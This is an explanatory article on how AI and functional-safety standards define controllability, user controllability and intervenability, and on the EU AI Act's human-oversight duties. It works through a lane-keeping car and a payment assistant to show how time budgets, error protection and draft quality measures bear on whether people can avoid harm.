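# User controllability: whether people can avoid harm once an AI system puts them at risk

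## What user controllability means in AI and safety standards

User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene in an AI system's operation appropriately and in time. The term comes from software quality, and *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 25059, lists it among the properties developers and buyers can use to judge an AI product. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes the two organizations' AI standards. Safety engineers, especially those working on road vehicles, had already used "controllability" for years to mean something different, the ability of people in a dangerous situation to avoid getting hurt.

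People confuse the two ideas because they overlap, but a product can do well on one and badly on the other. Anyone who builds the ability to intervene into a product, or judges whether a product has it, needs to know which idea a given document means.

### One hazard and three people

Suppose driver-assistance software is keeping a car in its lane on a city street at 50 kilometers per hour. A fault makes the software steer toward the curb, where a pedestrian is standing 30 meters ahead. The car covers that distance in a little over two seconds.

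The driver can brake or hold the wheel against the software. On dry asphalt, a hard stop from this speed takes about 13 meters, so the car stops short of the pedestrian only if braking begins within about 1.2 seconds. Steering back may still work slightly later. A front-seat passenger can shout or grab the wheel, which may help or make things worse. The pedestrian can step back, which takes perhaps half a second, so a pedestrian who is watching the road has slightly longer to react than the driver has to start braking.

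The driver and the pedestrian each have a time budget, meaning the time between the first sign of the hazard and the point after which that person can no longer avoid the harm. Their budgets differ even though the fault is the same. The driver's first sign is feeling the wheel move, while the pedestrian has to judge the path of an approaching car, and only the driver has controls to operate.

Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, has standard definitions of harm, hazard and hazardous event. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered national edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, takes them from the general safety standard IEC 61508. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm,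 and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. In the street example above, the hazard is the unwanted steering, the hazardous event is that steering with somebody in the way, and the harm is the pedestrian's broken leg.

These definitions suit cars and factory robots but fit credit-scoring systems poorly. A wrongly refused loan doesn't injure anyone or damage property, but the applicant may lose a house because of it. For systems of this kind, "harm" has to include any serious loss the system causes a person.

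Four terms for people also need defining. A user works with the system directly or gives it tasks. An operator runs or supervises it, often on behalf of others. In the car, the driver is both. In a robotaxi, the passenger is the user, and the operator may be in a control room in another city. ISO/IEC 25059 relies on both words but lists neither among its own terms, so readers can disagree about who is which. In AI standards, a controller is an authorized human or other external agent that exercises control over a system, which differs from the "data controller" of privacy law. An affected person is anyone the system can harm, including someone like the pedestrian, who is not a user, operator or controller.

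### Controllability as a property of the system

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines the terms that the other AI standards use. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in how the system functions. The definition does not mention harm, a time limit for intervening or any particular person.

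In the same vocabulary, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goals or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. By that definition, most products sold as autonomous are only automated. Several levels lie between no automation and autonomy. In conditional automation, an external agent stands ready to take over, while in full automation the system completes its whole mission unaided. A designer can still give someone a way to interrupt a fully automated system, but the level matters because, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, it determines how much the operator learns about the system's behavior and what options the operator has for intervening. As a system does more alone, its designers have to deliberately restore more of that information and more of those options.

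ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) covers how people can control an AI system. It is a technical specification, a grade below a full international standard. It starts from the engineering sense of control, which means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting the system when the two differ. A controller does this through control points, the parts of the interface where somebody can apply control. A control point can be a physical switch, a software function or a subsystem that receives signals. The control points available for a given purpose make up the span of control, which includes the wheel, the brake pedal and the off switch for a driver correcting lane-keeping software, but may be only one button for a robotaxi passenger.

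On this account designers can achieve controllability if the system meets two conditions:

- It can represent its state to a controller, well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

Both conditions are hard to meet. A "state" is a stage of the system's operation, visible through internal parameters or outward behavior. ISO/IEC TS 8200 recommends that each state last long enough for people to test it and act on it, be observable by qualified stakeholders (through logs or debugging tools, for example), and be reachable through defined operations. With deep learning, nobody can determine the full range of a model's outputs in advance, so there can always be unidentified states, and a dashboard can show the controller only the states its designers thought of. Engineers can therefore come close to meeting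 the first condition for the systems where intervention matters most, but they can't fully meet it.

The second condition can fail partway. When a system does not reach the state that the controller asked for, it can return to its original state and try again, but this takes time and other resources. A failed first attempt lasting half a second would use up about two fifths of the time the driver has to brake. Side effects on the system's surroundings can also remain after a successful intervention. According to the specification, designers cannot count on reversing these effects, and this needs care in fields such as material processing and manufacturing.

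Neither condition includes a time limit, so a system that shows its state and carries out every instruction ten seconds late would satisfy both as written. The introduction to TS 8200 does describe an ideal in which control passes to the person intervening within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and the specification counts time among the costs of control.

The specification calls the worst case an "out of control state," an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions." The causes it lists include broken communications, defects, limited resources and security problems. The term is narrower than its everyday meaning. A car whose driver has fallen asleep is not in an out of control state as long as the brake pedal works. Neither is a car that gives its driver no sign of what it is about to do, since it would still execute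 an instruction. Someone who tests a product only for out of control states will therefore find controls that don't work but miss cases where people didn't know they had to use them.

TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that performs the AI function and one that performs the control. The external agent that exercises control can be another piece of software, and even the human figure in the specification's diagram need not represent a human. A supervisory program that shuts down a faulty model can therefore make a system controllable even if the people nearby can do nothing to avoid harm, so conformity with TS 8200 is not evidence of user controllability.

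The other feature is that TS 8200 separates safe states from successful operation, so a system can fail to work as specified and remain safe, or work exactly as specified and be unsafe. The distinction is sound, since a brake that engages when it should not has failed safely. TS 8200 gives the example of a credit application system that blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted the repayment risk. This counts as a failure but need not put the system in an unsafe state. Whether the state counts as safe depends on whose consequences the designers decided to count. TS 8200 describes a safe state as one without unwanted consequences, so the classification is reasonable from the lender's side but odd from that of the applicant, who has just been wrongly refused a loan.

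### User controllability in ISO/IEC 25059

A quality model is a structured list of properties that developers can use to write requirements and evaluators can use to check products. ISO/IEC 25059 extends the general software quality model, ISO/IEC 25010, to AI systems, and user controllability is one of the properties it adds. The standard defines user controllability by how far users are able to step in, both "appropriately" and promptly, while an AI system is running.

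The definition in ISO/IEC 25059 differs from the one in ISO/IEC 22989 in three ways. It treats controllability as a matter of degree, so one product can be more controllable than another. It names the user as the person who intervenes. It also adds that the intervention must be appropriate and timely, without giving a number for either. According to TS 8200, ISO/IEC 25059 emphasizes the interface through which a controller acts, while TS 8200 itself emphasizes the functions behind that interface.

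The word "appropriately" deserves more attention than it tends to get, because a prompt intervention can still be wrong. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over. The driver acted in time and the car accepted the instruction, but the takeover added risk. The car had not conveyed its information about the road, so it failed the first condition of TS 8200. An evaluator who measured only how fast people can take control, and not what they know when they do, would score this car well.

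The same standard also defines a related property, intervenability, as the degree to which an operator can intervene "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard." According to the explanatory clause, intervenability depends chiefly on being able to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one, and is "more fundamental from a quality perspective" than operability, the general ease of operating a product. This is the first of the AI definitions covered here to mention harm, but it assigns the task of preventing harm to the operator.

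A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is being developed but does not appear to have been published yet. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) voted on the European version of the draft, *Quality models for AI systems*, from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026, in parallel with ISO's vote. In June 2026, the ISO catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* still listed the second edition as under development, at the stage that marks the close of voting. In September, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on a website about software quality, referred to a final draft that will replace the 2023 text. CEN's entry gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date. The 2023 edition therefore remains the one to cite in a contract or conformity claim, and the draft indicates what may change.

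CEN's draft leaves the definitions of user controllability and intervenability unchanged. It renames usability "interaction capability," in line with the current ISO/IEC 25010, and keeps user controllability under it. In the clause explaining user controllability, the 2023 edition refers to "a human or another external agent" who can intervene. The draft replaces this with "a controller" and adopts TS 8200's definition, under which a controller must be authorized. The defined term still contains the word "user." If both wordings remain in the final text, the definition will cover users without authorization, but the explanation will not.

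### Controllability as something people can do

ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles (second edition, 2018), defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time, possibly with outside help. According to a note to the definition, these people can include the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle. This covers a pedestrian at the curb, whom none of the AI definitions include.

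Under ISO 26262, an assessor estimates people's ability to avoid harm in each hazardous event on a scale from C0 to C3, along with how severe the harm would be and how often people are exposed to the situation. Unwanted steering is easier to survive at walking pace in an empty car park than at speed beside a crowded pavement, so the controllability estimate applies to a fault in a particular setting rather than to the car as a whole.

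People can also avoid harm without using an interface. A pedestrian who steps back from the curb can avoid harm without instructing the machine, changing the system's state or using a control point. A designer can therefore improve controllability in this sense without adding controls, for example by slowing steering movements so that everyone has more time to react, or by adding a warning sound that people in the street can hear.

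ISO 26262 covers physical injury and damage to people's health, so it does not apply to the refused loan. It also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. A learned vision model that works as its developers trained it but fails to detect a pedestrian at dusk has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. For such cases, engineers use the companion standard ISO 21448, which covers the limits of a system's intended performance. Designers also cannot work out which controls to build from an estimate that most drivers would avoid a collision.

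### What follows from the wording

The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Term | Source | Who intervenes or reacts | Time in the definition? | Harm in the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | ISO/IEC 22989 | A human or another external agent | No | No |
| Controllability | TS 8200 | An authorized controller, human or not | No | No |
| User controllability | ISO/IEC 25059 | A user | Yes | No |
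| Intervenability | ISO/IEC 25059 | An operator | Yes | Yes |
| Controllability | ISO 26262 | The persons involved, inside and outside the vehicle | Yes | Yes |

A product can score high on the third row and low on the last. Suppose the lane-keeping software has a large, well-marked off switch that works at once, and its worst fault puts the car on the pavement in four tenths of a second. In ordinary use the driver can intervene whenever the software misjudges a bend, so an evaluator has good grounds to credit the product with user controllability. But the driver cannot use the switch in time to stop that one fault. Conversely, a delivery robot that moves at walking pace may give passers-by no controls, yet they can avoid it by moving aside.

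Leaving harm out of the definition of user controllability can be defended, because most interventions in AI systems have nothing to do with danger. A translator who corrects a suggested sentence, or an analyst who stops a report halfway through, exercises user controllability, and a definition tied to harm would exclude them. The explanatory clause in the 2023 edition also gives "negative consequences" as the reason for wanting the property. The omission is a problem only when someone offers a good result on user controllability as evidence of safety, because the definition alone cannot support that conclusion.

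The arrangement of the quality model makes that slip easier. In the draft second edition, user controllability sits under interaction capability, next to learnability, user engagement and user error protection (a product's ability to prevent operating mistakes). Safety is a separate heading with five entries, none of which is about a person stepping in: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. Intervenability appears under security, which arc42 describes in terms of protecting information and giving people the access to data they are authorized to have. If a team gives each heading to a different specialist, as large companies do, an interface designer may well test whether the stop button is easy to use and a security engineer decide who may press it, while the safety engineer assumes that one of them has checked whether anyone can press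 it in time.

Assigning harm prevention to the operator makes sense in a power plant or a control room, where operators have training and instruments, but it suits the robotaxi less well. The passenger may be the first to see that the car is heading into a flooded underpass, while the operator is supervising a dozen other vehicles. Under ISO/IEC 25059, the passenger's ability to intervene counts toward user controllability and the operator's ability to prevent the harm counts toward intervenability, but the standard has no separate term for the passenger's ability to prevent the harm.

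TS 8200 further limits who can exercise control with the word "authorized." This helps keep out vandals, thieves and hackers, and a vehicle that any stranger could stop by radio would be dangerous. But the requirement also leaves out many of the people with the most at stake, such as pedestrians, loan applicants and patients whose scans a model has misread. ISO/IEC 22989 covers some of them as "AI subjects" in its list of stakeholder roles, alongside providers, producers and customers, but none of the definitions of controllability uses that role. A designer can close part of the gap and still follow the specification by authorizing everyone present to use one particular control point, as the owner of an escalator does with the red button at its foot. However, someone has to decide to do this, and a team that reads "controller" as "our staff" won't consider it.

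Some researchers find the whole family of definitions too thin to build from. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that existing descriptions of controllability give too little guidance for designing how people and AI interact. It also sets a requirement that the standards pass over: users should not have to watch the system in detail, or intervene again and again as a matter of routine. People who trust a system too little burden themselves with needless checking, and the performance of human and machine together suffers. A high degree of controllability that people can reach only through constant vigilance is, on this view, a poor design. (The paper uses "intervenability" for a property that serves users generally, which is broader than the operator's property in ISO/IEC 25059.)

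### Oversight, control and Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, uses the term "human oversight" where the standards use "control". A person or a program can exert control on a system through its control points, whereas oversight is a job that people hold. *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper of March 2026, explains the difference in causal terms. A human in the loop is part of the decision process itself, so no decision is made without them. An overseer stands outside the process and corrects it. The paper counts someone as an overseer only if they are systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and in a position to do both, so as to reduce the risks substantially.

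Oversight in this sense requires controllability, which ISO/IEC TS 8200 calls its "technical prerequisite," but a machine with a stop button is controllable even when nobody is overseeing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, stresses that oversight is deliberate and treats it as one part of risk management because it cannot address every risk. Overseers may be people trained to take over control, experts who assess individual outputs and unusual cases, or technical staff who understand the system's failures.

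Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes its fourth paragraph as requiring that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Most of these abilities correspond to the two conditions of TS 8200. Understanding and interpreting depend on the system showing its state, and overriding and stopping depend on its accepting instructions. Staying alert to automation bias has no counterpart in TS 8200. The bias is a failing of the person, so a system can meet both conditions while the overseer approves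 everything it proposes.

The Act describes these people as "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned," as quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The deployer, the organization that uses the system, assigns them, and Article 26 requires it to choose people with the competence, training and authority for the task. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same division of duties, in which the provider must make oversight possible and the deployer must staff it. In a bank that scores loan applications by AI, the overseer is a bank employee. The applicant benefits from Article 14 but gains no power to intervene under it. In this respect the Act is closer to intervenability than to ISO 26262, since it aims to prevent harm to people outside the organization but gives the means of preventing it to people inside. Article 14 does not apply directly to the car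 on the city street, because the Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's rules on vehicle approval.

*Regulating AI Agents* doubts that the listed abilities are realistic for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. The provision assumes that an overseer can follow the system's behavior in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. These assumptions, which are also the two conditions in TS 8200, may be false.

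The oversight duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 would have applied them to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but changes made in 2026 delayed them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, written in September 2026, gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for the transparency duties in Article 50 and implies late 2027 for the oversight duties. It argues that until then, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. Late 2027 matches the European Commission's November 2025 proposal, which set latest dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Providers can find the exact date in the amended regulation.

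### Override, exit and opt-out

People who want to avoid harm from an AI system can act in three ways, and each works at a different moment.

An override replaces or corrects what a system is doing after the system has begun to act or has produced an output. It has to take effect within the time budget, before the harm occurs. The driver has a second to override the software by steering back toward the middle of the lane, while the loan officer has days to override a score by setting it aside before the refusal goes out. An override needs a control point and, under TS 8200, authorization.

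A person exits by ending their use of the system or moving out of its reach. For example, a robotaxi passenger can ask the car to pull over and get out, and a pedestrian can step back from the curb. People can exit before the system acts or while it is acting, and in the second case the time budget limits them as much as it limits the driver. Exiting protects the person who leaves but usually doesn't change what the system does to others. The person may also lose something they wanted, as when a loan applicant avoids being scored by withdrawing the application and therefore doesn't get the loan.

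An opt-out is a choice not to be subject to a system, or to one of its functions, while keeping the underlying service. A driver who switches off lane-keeping before setting out can still drive the car, and a loan applicant who opts for a human assessment at the start still gets a decision. Because people opt out in advance, they don't have to react quickly, but they do have to know about the system early enough. An applicant who first learns of the scoring system from the refusal letter can no longer opt out and has to ask someone at the bank to override the result.

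## Deciding whether to prevent the mistake or make the harm avoidable

People override, leave or opt out of a system because of something it does. Designers can also try to prevent the user's own mistakes, for example by making it harder to type the wrong amount or press the wrong button. The general software quality model ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO/IEC, *Systems and software engineering*, 2023) calls this user error protection, defined as the "capability of a product to prevent operation errors." Because the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 puts it under the same heading as user controllability, a team short of time may count work on one as progress on the other. That is roughly right for some hazards, but for others work on one does nothing to improve the other.

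### How the two differ

User error protection acts before a hazard arises. For example, a banking app can reject an impossible account number before any money leaves the account, and the user can take as long as they need to correct it. User controllability matters once the system has started to do something unexpected, so the user has limited time to avoid harm.

The two approaches also deal with different faults. In the street example from the previous section, the driver made no mistake, so checking the driver's inputs would not have helped. Being able to brake helps whatever the cause, whether a broken sensor, a badly trained model or the driver's decision to switch on lane-keeping in a narrow street.

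A user's mistake can be hard to distinguish from a system's fault. ISO's draft standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The definition excludes malfunctions, and the draft uses "use error" instead of "user error" to avoid implying that the user is to blame. But a car's learned model can misread the road without malfunctioning, and the manufacturer could then record the driver's failure to brake as a use error. A team that classifies the accident this way will probably respond with training and warnings, even though the driver had too little time to brake.

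User error protection helps the person operating the product, and it helps other people only when the harm would have started with the operator's mistake. User controllability also gives only the user a way to act, but the user can protect a pedestrian with it whatever the cause of the danger. Neither property gives pedestrians a way to protect themselves. The ergonomics draft also leaves them out, because it limits user-system interaction to intended users.

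### What the draft measures count

ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a January 2026 draft of ISO/IEC 25023, proposes ways to measure the properties in ISO/IEC 25010. It gives four measures for user error protection and lists a fifth, for undo, under operability. Each is a fraction, and 1 is the best score.

| Measure | Heading in the draft | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
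| Avoidance of use error | User error protection | Actions and inputs the product validates | Actions and inputs the specification requires it to validate |
| Error message resolvability | User error protection | Messages that give the reason and, where possible, a remedy | All error messages |
| User entry error correction | User error protection | Entry errors the product corrects or suggests corrections for | Entry errors the product detects |
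| User error recoverability | User error protection | Operation errors the product corrects without human intervention | Operation errors users made |
| Undo capability | Operability | Tasks that offer undo or ask for reconfirmation | Tasks where users could benefit from either |

These scores depend on their denominators as much as their numerators. Avoidance of use error compares the product with its own specification, so a team that specifies few checks can easily score 1. To address this, the draft suggests watching representative users from early in development and adding the inputs they get wrong. Entry error correction leaves out errors that nobody detects. For example, if a user enters a well-formed account number that belongs to a stranger, the error appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

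The recoverability measure shows that the line between preventing an error and making its harm avoidable is blurred. The definition in ISO/IEC 25010 covers only prevention, but the measure counts errors that the product recovers from after they happen. It is still a poor substitute for a measure of user controllability, because it counts only recovery without human intervention. For cases where a user notices the mistake and reverses it, the nearest measure is undo capability, which is listed under another heading.

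Undo capability counts a task the same whether it asks the user to reconfirm before the action or lets them undo it afterward. The draft also counts confirmation prompts under avoidance of use error, with the example of an application that makes the user confirm each file deletion. One dialog box can therefore raise the score for both properties, even if it doesn't let the user reverse anything.

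The overlap matters more to an evaluator choosing what to measure than to a user who has just pressed the wrong key, since the user's file survives either way. The draft recommends the four error protection measures as part of a baseline, which evaluators may cut only with a justification, but it makes the undo measure optional. An evaluator could therefore follow the draft exactly without testing whether users can reverse their actions.

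ISO/IEC sets no pass marks in the draft because acceptable values depend on the product and its users. The details may also change. By June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed the draft of *Systems and software engineering* under a new number, ISO/IEC DIS 25000-23, and showed that voting had closed. The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 25023 was still the published version.

### The same distinction in usability work

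Usability specialists made a similar distinction decades earlier. Jakob Nielsen's *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics* compared several published sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb, with a database of known software problems to find which heuristics best explained the problems people had. It used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding items that vary together, to help derive a set of nine heuristics, in which "user control and freedom" and "error prevention" were separate items.

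Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics* summarizes user control and freedom as giving people a clearly marked "emergency exit" from a state they did not want. An older wording, reproduced in Aalto University's *Notes on Design and Theming*, also includes undo and redo in that heuristic but puts confirmation under error prevention. Separating them this way is tidier than the ISO/IEC draft, which counts undo and reconfirmation together.

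But the emergency exit is for people who chose a function by mistake. Both heuristics address user mistakes, and they differ mainly in whether they apply before or after the mistake. A designer who follows both may still provide no way to stop a system that goes wrong on its own. This was less of a concern when software mostly waited for instructions.

ISO groups recovery with errors, whereas Nielsen's older wording groups undo with user control. The contents of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), the published edition of ISO 9241-110, list interruption by the user under "controllability" and list avoiding, tolerating and recovering from errors under "use error robustness." A companion part of the series, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2021), quotes the principle of controllability as letting the user keep control of the interface and the interactions,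 including their speed, sequence and how far users can tailor them. Someone who slows down a voice assistant's speech is exercising controllability in this sense, even though no harm is expected.

The 2019 draft of ISO 9241-110 states that its principles can overlap and lists each recommendation only once, on the grounds that using the recommendations matters more than categorizing them. That is sensible for designing a form, but someone assessing a hazard needs to know which category a feature belongs to, because a feature that works only before the action, or only on the user's own mistakes, leaves part of the hazard unaddressed.

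### Three questions to ask about each hazard

A team can choose between the two properties by asking three questions about each hazard:

1. Can a user's mistake cause it?
2. Can the design remove it?
3. What is left for people to avoid?

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), which advises people who write standards on safety, sets an order for reducing risk. Designers start with inherently safe design, which means changing the product to remove or reduce the hazard. Guards and protective devices come next, and information for users comes last. The guide uses this order because a safe design is likely to stay safe, while even good guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow the information they get.

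Human reaction comes late in this order because someone has to notice the danger, understand it and act in time, every time. Under the guide, emergency stops are complementary protective measures, which designers may have to add to the guards, and information cannot replace safe design or guards. The guide still counts the possibility of avoiding harm as one of three factors that determine how probable the harm is, along with how often people are exposed to the hazard and how likely a hazardous event is.

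Different kinds of user error protection belong at different levels of Guide 51's order of risk reduction. Replacing a free-text field with a short list of valid choices is inherently safe design, because the user can no longer enter an invalid value. A check that rejects bad entries works like a guard. A confirmation prompt is closer to information, since it works only if the user reads it. The draft measure of use error avoidance gives a confirmation prompt the same credit as a check that the user cannot dismiss, but Guide 51 gives designers good reason not to treat the two as equal.

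Suppose a company is building a payment assistant, an AI agent that reads invoices and pays them from the user's bank account. The table applies the three questions to three of the assistant's hazards.

| Hazard | Can a user's mistake cause it? | What can the design remove? | What is left for people to avoid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment is ten times too large | Yes, by typing an extra zero; the assistant can also misread the amount | Any payment above a fixed cap | Wrong amounts below the cap |
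| Money goes to a stranger's account | Yes, by mistyping the number; the assistant can also misread it | Any payment to an account the user has not approved | Payments to the wrong approved account |
| The assistant pays a bill twice | Yes, by asking twice; the assistant can also lose track | A second payment against the same invoice number | Duplicates with different invoice numbers |

Every answer in the second column is yes, with a further point added. Such answers will be common with AI agents, because the agent does things that the user used to do and can make many of the same mistakes. Checking what the user types deals with only half of the problem in each row. The designer is still responsible for a user's predictable mistakes, since Guide 51 includes "readily predictable human behaviour" in the misuse that designers should expect.

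Designers can't list all of a learned model's failures in advance, so they can't design them all out. This is one objection to the order, but designers can still limit what the model's decisions do. The cap on payments works whether the wrong amount came from a typing slip, a misread invoice or a cause nobody has thought of. However, the cap makes the assistant less useful, and one low enough to prevent every serious loss may also block a rent payment.

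To answer the third question, the team has to work out who will be there, what they will notice, how long they will have and what they can do. If people could not avoid the harm, the team goes back to the second question and changes the design. Guide 51 describes risk reduction as the same kind of loop, which ends only when the remaining risk is tolerable. It also tells designers to start by identifying everyone the product affects, including vulnerable consumers who may not understand the hazard. A plan for avoiding harm that works for the company's testers may not work for these consumers.

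Newer guidance gives people a larger role in reducing risk. BSI's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system*, the British listing of IEC Guide 127, covers situations in which people, machines and their surroundings reduce risk together. It adds mainly to the guards and complementary measures in the second step of Guide 51, and these can include protective measures that the user takes. Because it supplements Guide 51, it does not allow designers to start by relying on the user's reactions.

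### When one property damages the other

Guide 51 says that a measure against one risk should not create another intolerable risk. Error protection can create such a risk when it blocks an action that somebody needs to take. A child lock on a rear door stops children from stepping into traffic, but it also traps a robotaxi passenger if the car fills with smoke.

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a hospital trial of software that all but blocked clinicians from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that increases its effect. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57 percent of the alerts, compared with 14 percent in the control group. The block worked well at preventing errors, but the trial ended early because it had delayed treatment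 for four patients. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but these patients had made no mistake and had no way to override the software. A lockout on a consequential action therefore needs an override that someone can use in the time available, even if that person has to give a reason.

Controls can also cause mistakes, because the easier a stop button is to press, the more often someone will press it by accident. Asking for confirmation before stopping can take too long. A prompt that takes two seconds to read lasts longer than the 1.2 seconds the driver had in the street example. It is usually better to let people stop the system at once and to ask for confirmation before it starts again. This works only if stopping is fairly safe, which it may not be for a car in the fast lane.

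Another weakness of confirmations is that people stop reading them. Psychologists use the term habituation for the weakening of a response with repetition. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell less when the warnings changed in appearance. Brain scans measure attention rather than decisions, so this explains why people might click through a warning, but not how often they do.

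Field data fill part of that gap. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. Habituation explains only part of this, because many alerts did not matter for the patient and clinicians were right to dismiss them. But even correct dismissals give clinicians practice at dismissing the next alert, which may matter.

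People do not ignore every warning, however. In *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) analyzed about 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but about 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. A warning's design and how often it is a false alarm probably both affect whether people heed it. Guide 51 similarly advises against unnecessary information because it lowers the value of the safety information people need.

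A team should save confirmations for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, and the prompt should show what is about to happen, such as the amount and payee of a payment. Where an action can be reversed, undo is usually the better choice because it requires no extra step when nothing has gone wrong. However, the user has to notice the problem while the action can still be reversed.

### Illustrative example: scoring the payment assistant

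Suppose the payment assistant's specification lists 20 risky inputs and the assistant validates 18 of them. Its score for avoidance of use error is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90. It carries out eight kinds of consequential task, such as paying a new supplier or changing a standing order, and offers undo or reconfirmation on two. Its score for undo capability is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. (The numbers are invented.)

The score of 0.90 gives every input the same weight, so it is the same whether the two unchecked inputs are a payment reference and an account nickname or the amount and the account number. It also depends on which inputs the team lists in the specification. If the team removes the two unchecked inputs, the score rises to 18 ÷ 18 = 1.00 without any change to the product. Some of the 18 checks may be confirmation prompts that users have learned to click away. The measure covers only what the user does, so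 it excludes payments that go wrong because the assistant misread an invoice.

The 0.25 is just as hard to interpret, although it looks worse. It doesn't reflect how often people use the assistant for each task, and the two covered tasks might account for nearly all the payments. It also doesn't reflect when people notice a mistake or how long they have to undo it. An undo button that works for ten seconds counts in full, even if the user won't see the mistake until the bank statement arrives. A joint account holder who has never opened the assistant can also lose money, and has no undo button.

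The team could raise this score to 8 ÷ 8 = 1.00 by adding a confirmation prompt to the other six tasks. This would not make any more payments reversible, and the extra prompts would make users less likely to read any of them. Preventing the assistant from paying accounts the user had not approved would remove most of the second hazard in the table, but it would not change either score.

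## Rating whether people at risk could avoid the harm

After designers remove the hazards they can, safety engineers estimate how likely people are to avoid harm from the remaining hazards in time. They record this estimate as a controllability rating and use it to decide how rigorously to build the system, so overestimating controllability leads to too few safeguards.

### The order of the assessment

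An assessor can work through the question in five steps:

1. Describe the hazardous event: what goes wrong, where, and how fast.
2. List everyone the event can harm and everyone who could prevent the harm.
3. Work out each person's time budget.
4. For each person, estimate how long it takes to notice the first sign, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and how long the system then takes to respond.
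5. Add up these times and compare the total with the time budget.

The harm is avoidable only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + system response < time budget.

Meeting this condition is not enough, because a person can react in time and do the wrong thing. In *Agonising over ASILs*, a paper on assessing electric motors built into a car's wheels, Ellims and Monkhouse give the example of an inexperienced driver whose front wheels lose grip on ice. The driver's learned response may be to turn the steering wheel further, which makes the skid worse.

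The first step can take a lot of work because the same fault may be harmless in one setting and deadly in another. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe National Transportation Systems Center assessed a generic lane-centering system and the steering and braking systems it depends on. Its analysts worked through 48 driving situations for lane centering and 201 for the brakes.

### A driver and a pedestrian in the same event

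In the street example, the car is traveling at 50 kilometers per hour (13.9 meters per second) toward a pedestrian 30 meters ahead, and the driver has 1.2 seconds to brake.

The car reaches the pedestrian after 30 ÷ 13.9 = 2.2 seconds. If nobody on the pavement could see the change of direction for the first 0.3 seconds, the pedestrian's time budget is about 1.9 seconds.

| Stage (seconds) | Attentive driver | Disengaged driver | Pedestrian watching the road | Pedestrian looking at a phone |
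|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Understanding | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deciding | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Acting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| System response | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **1.8** | **1.6** | **2.6** |
| **Time budget** | **1.2** | **1.2** | **1.9** | **1.9** |
| Avoids the harm? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The times in the table are assumptions, except for the disengaged driver's extra 0.8 seconds. According to the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, drivers in simulator studies took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer than usual to brake after less than an hour of automated driving. The table uses the lower figure and, for simplicity, assigns all of it to noticing.

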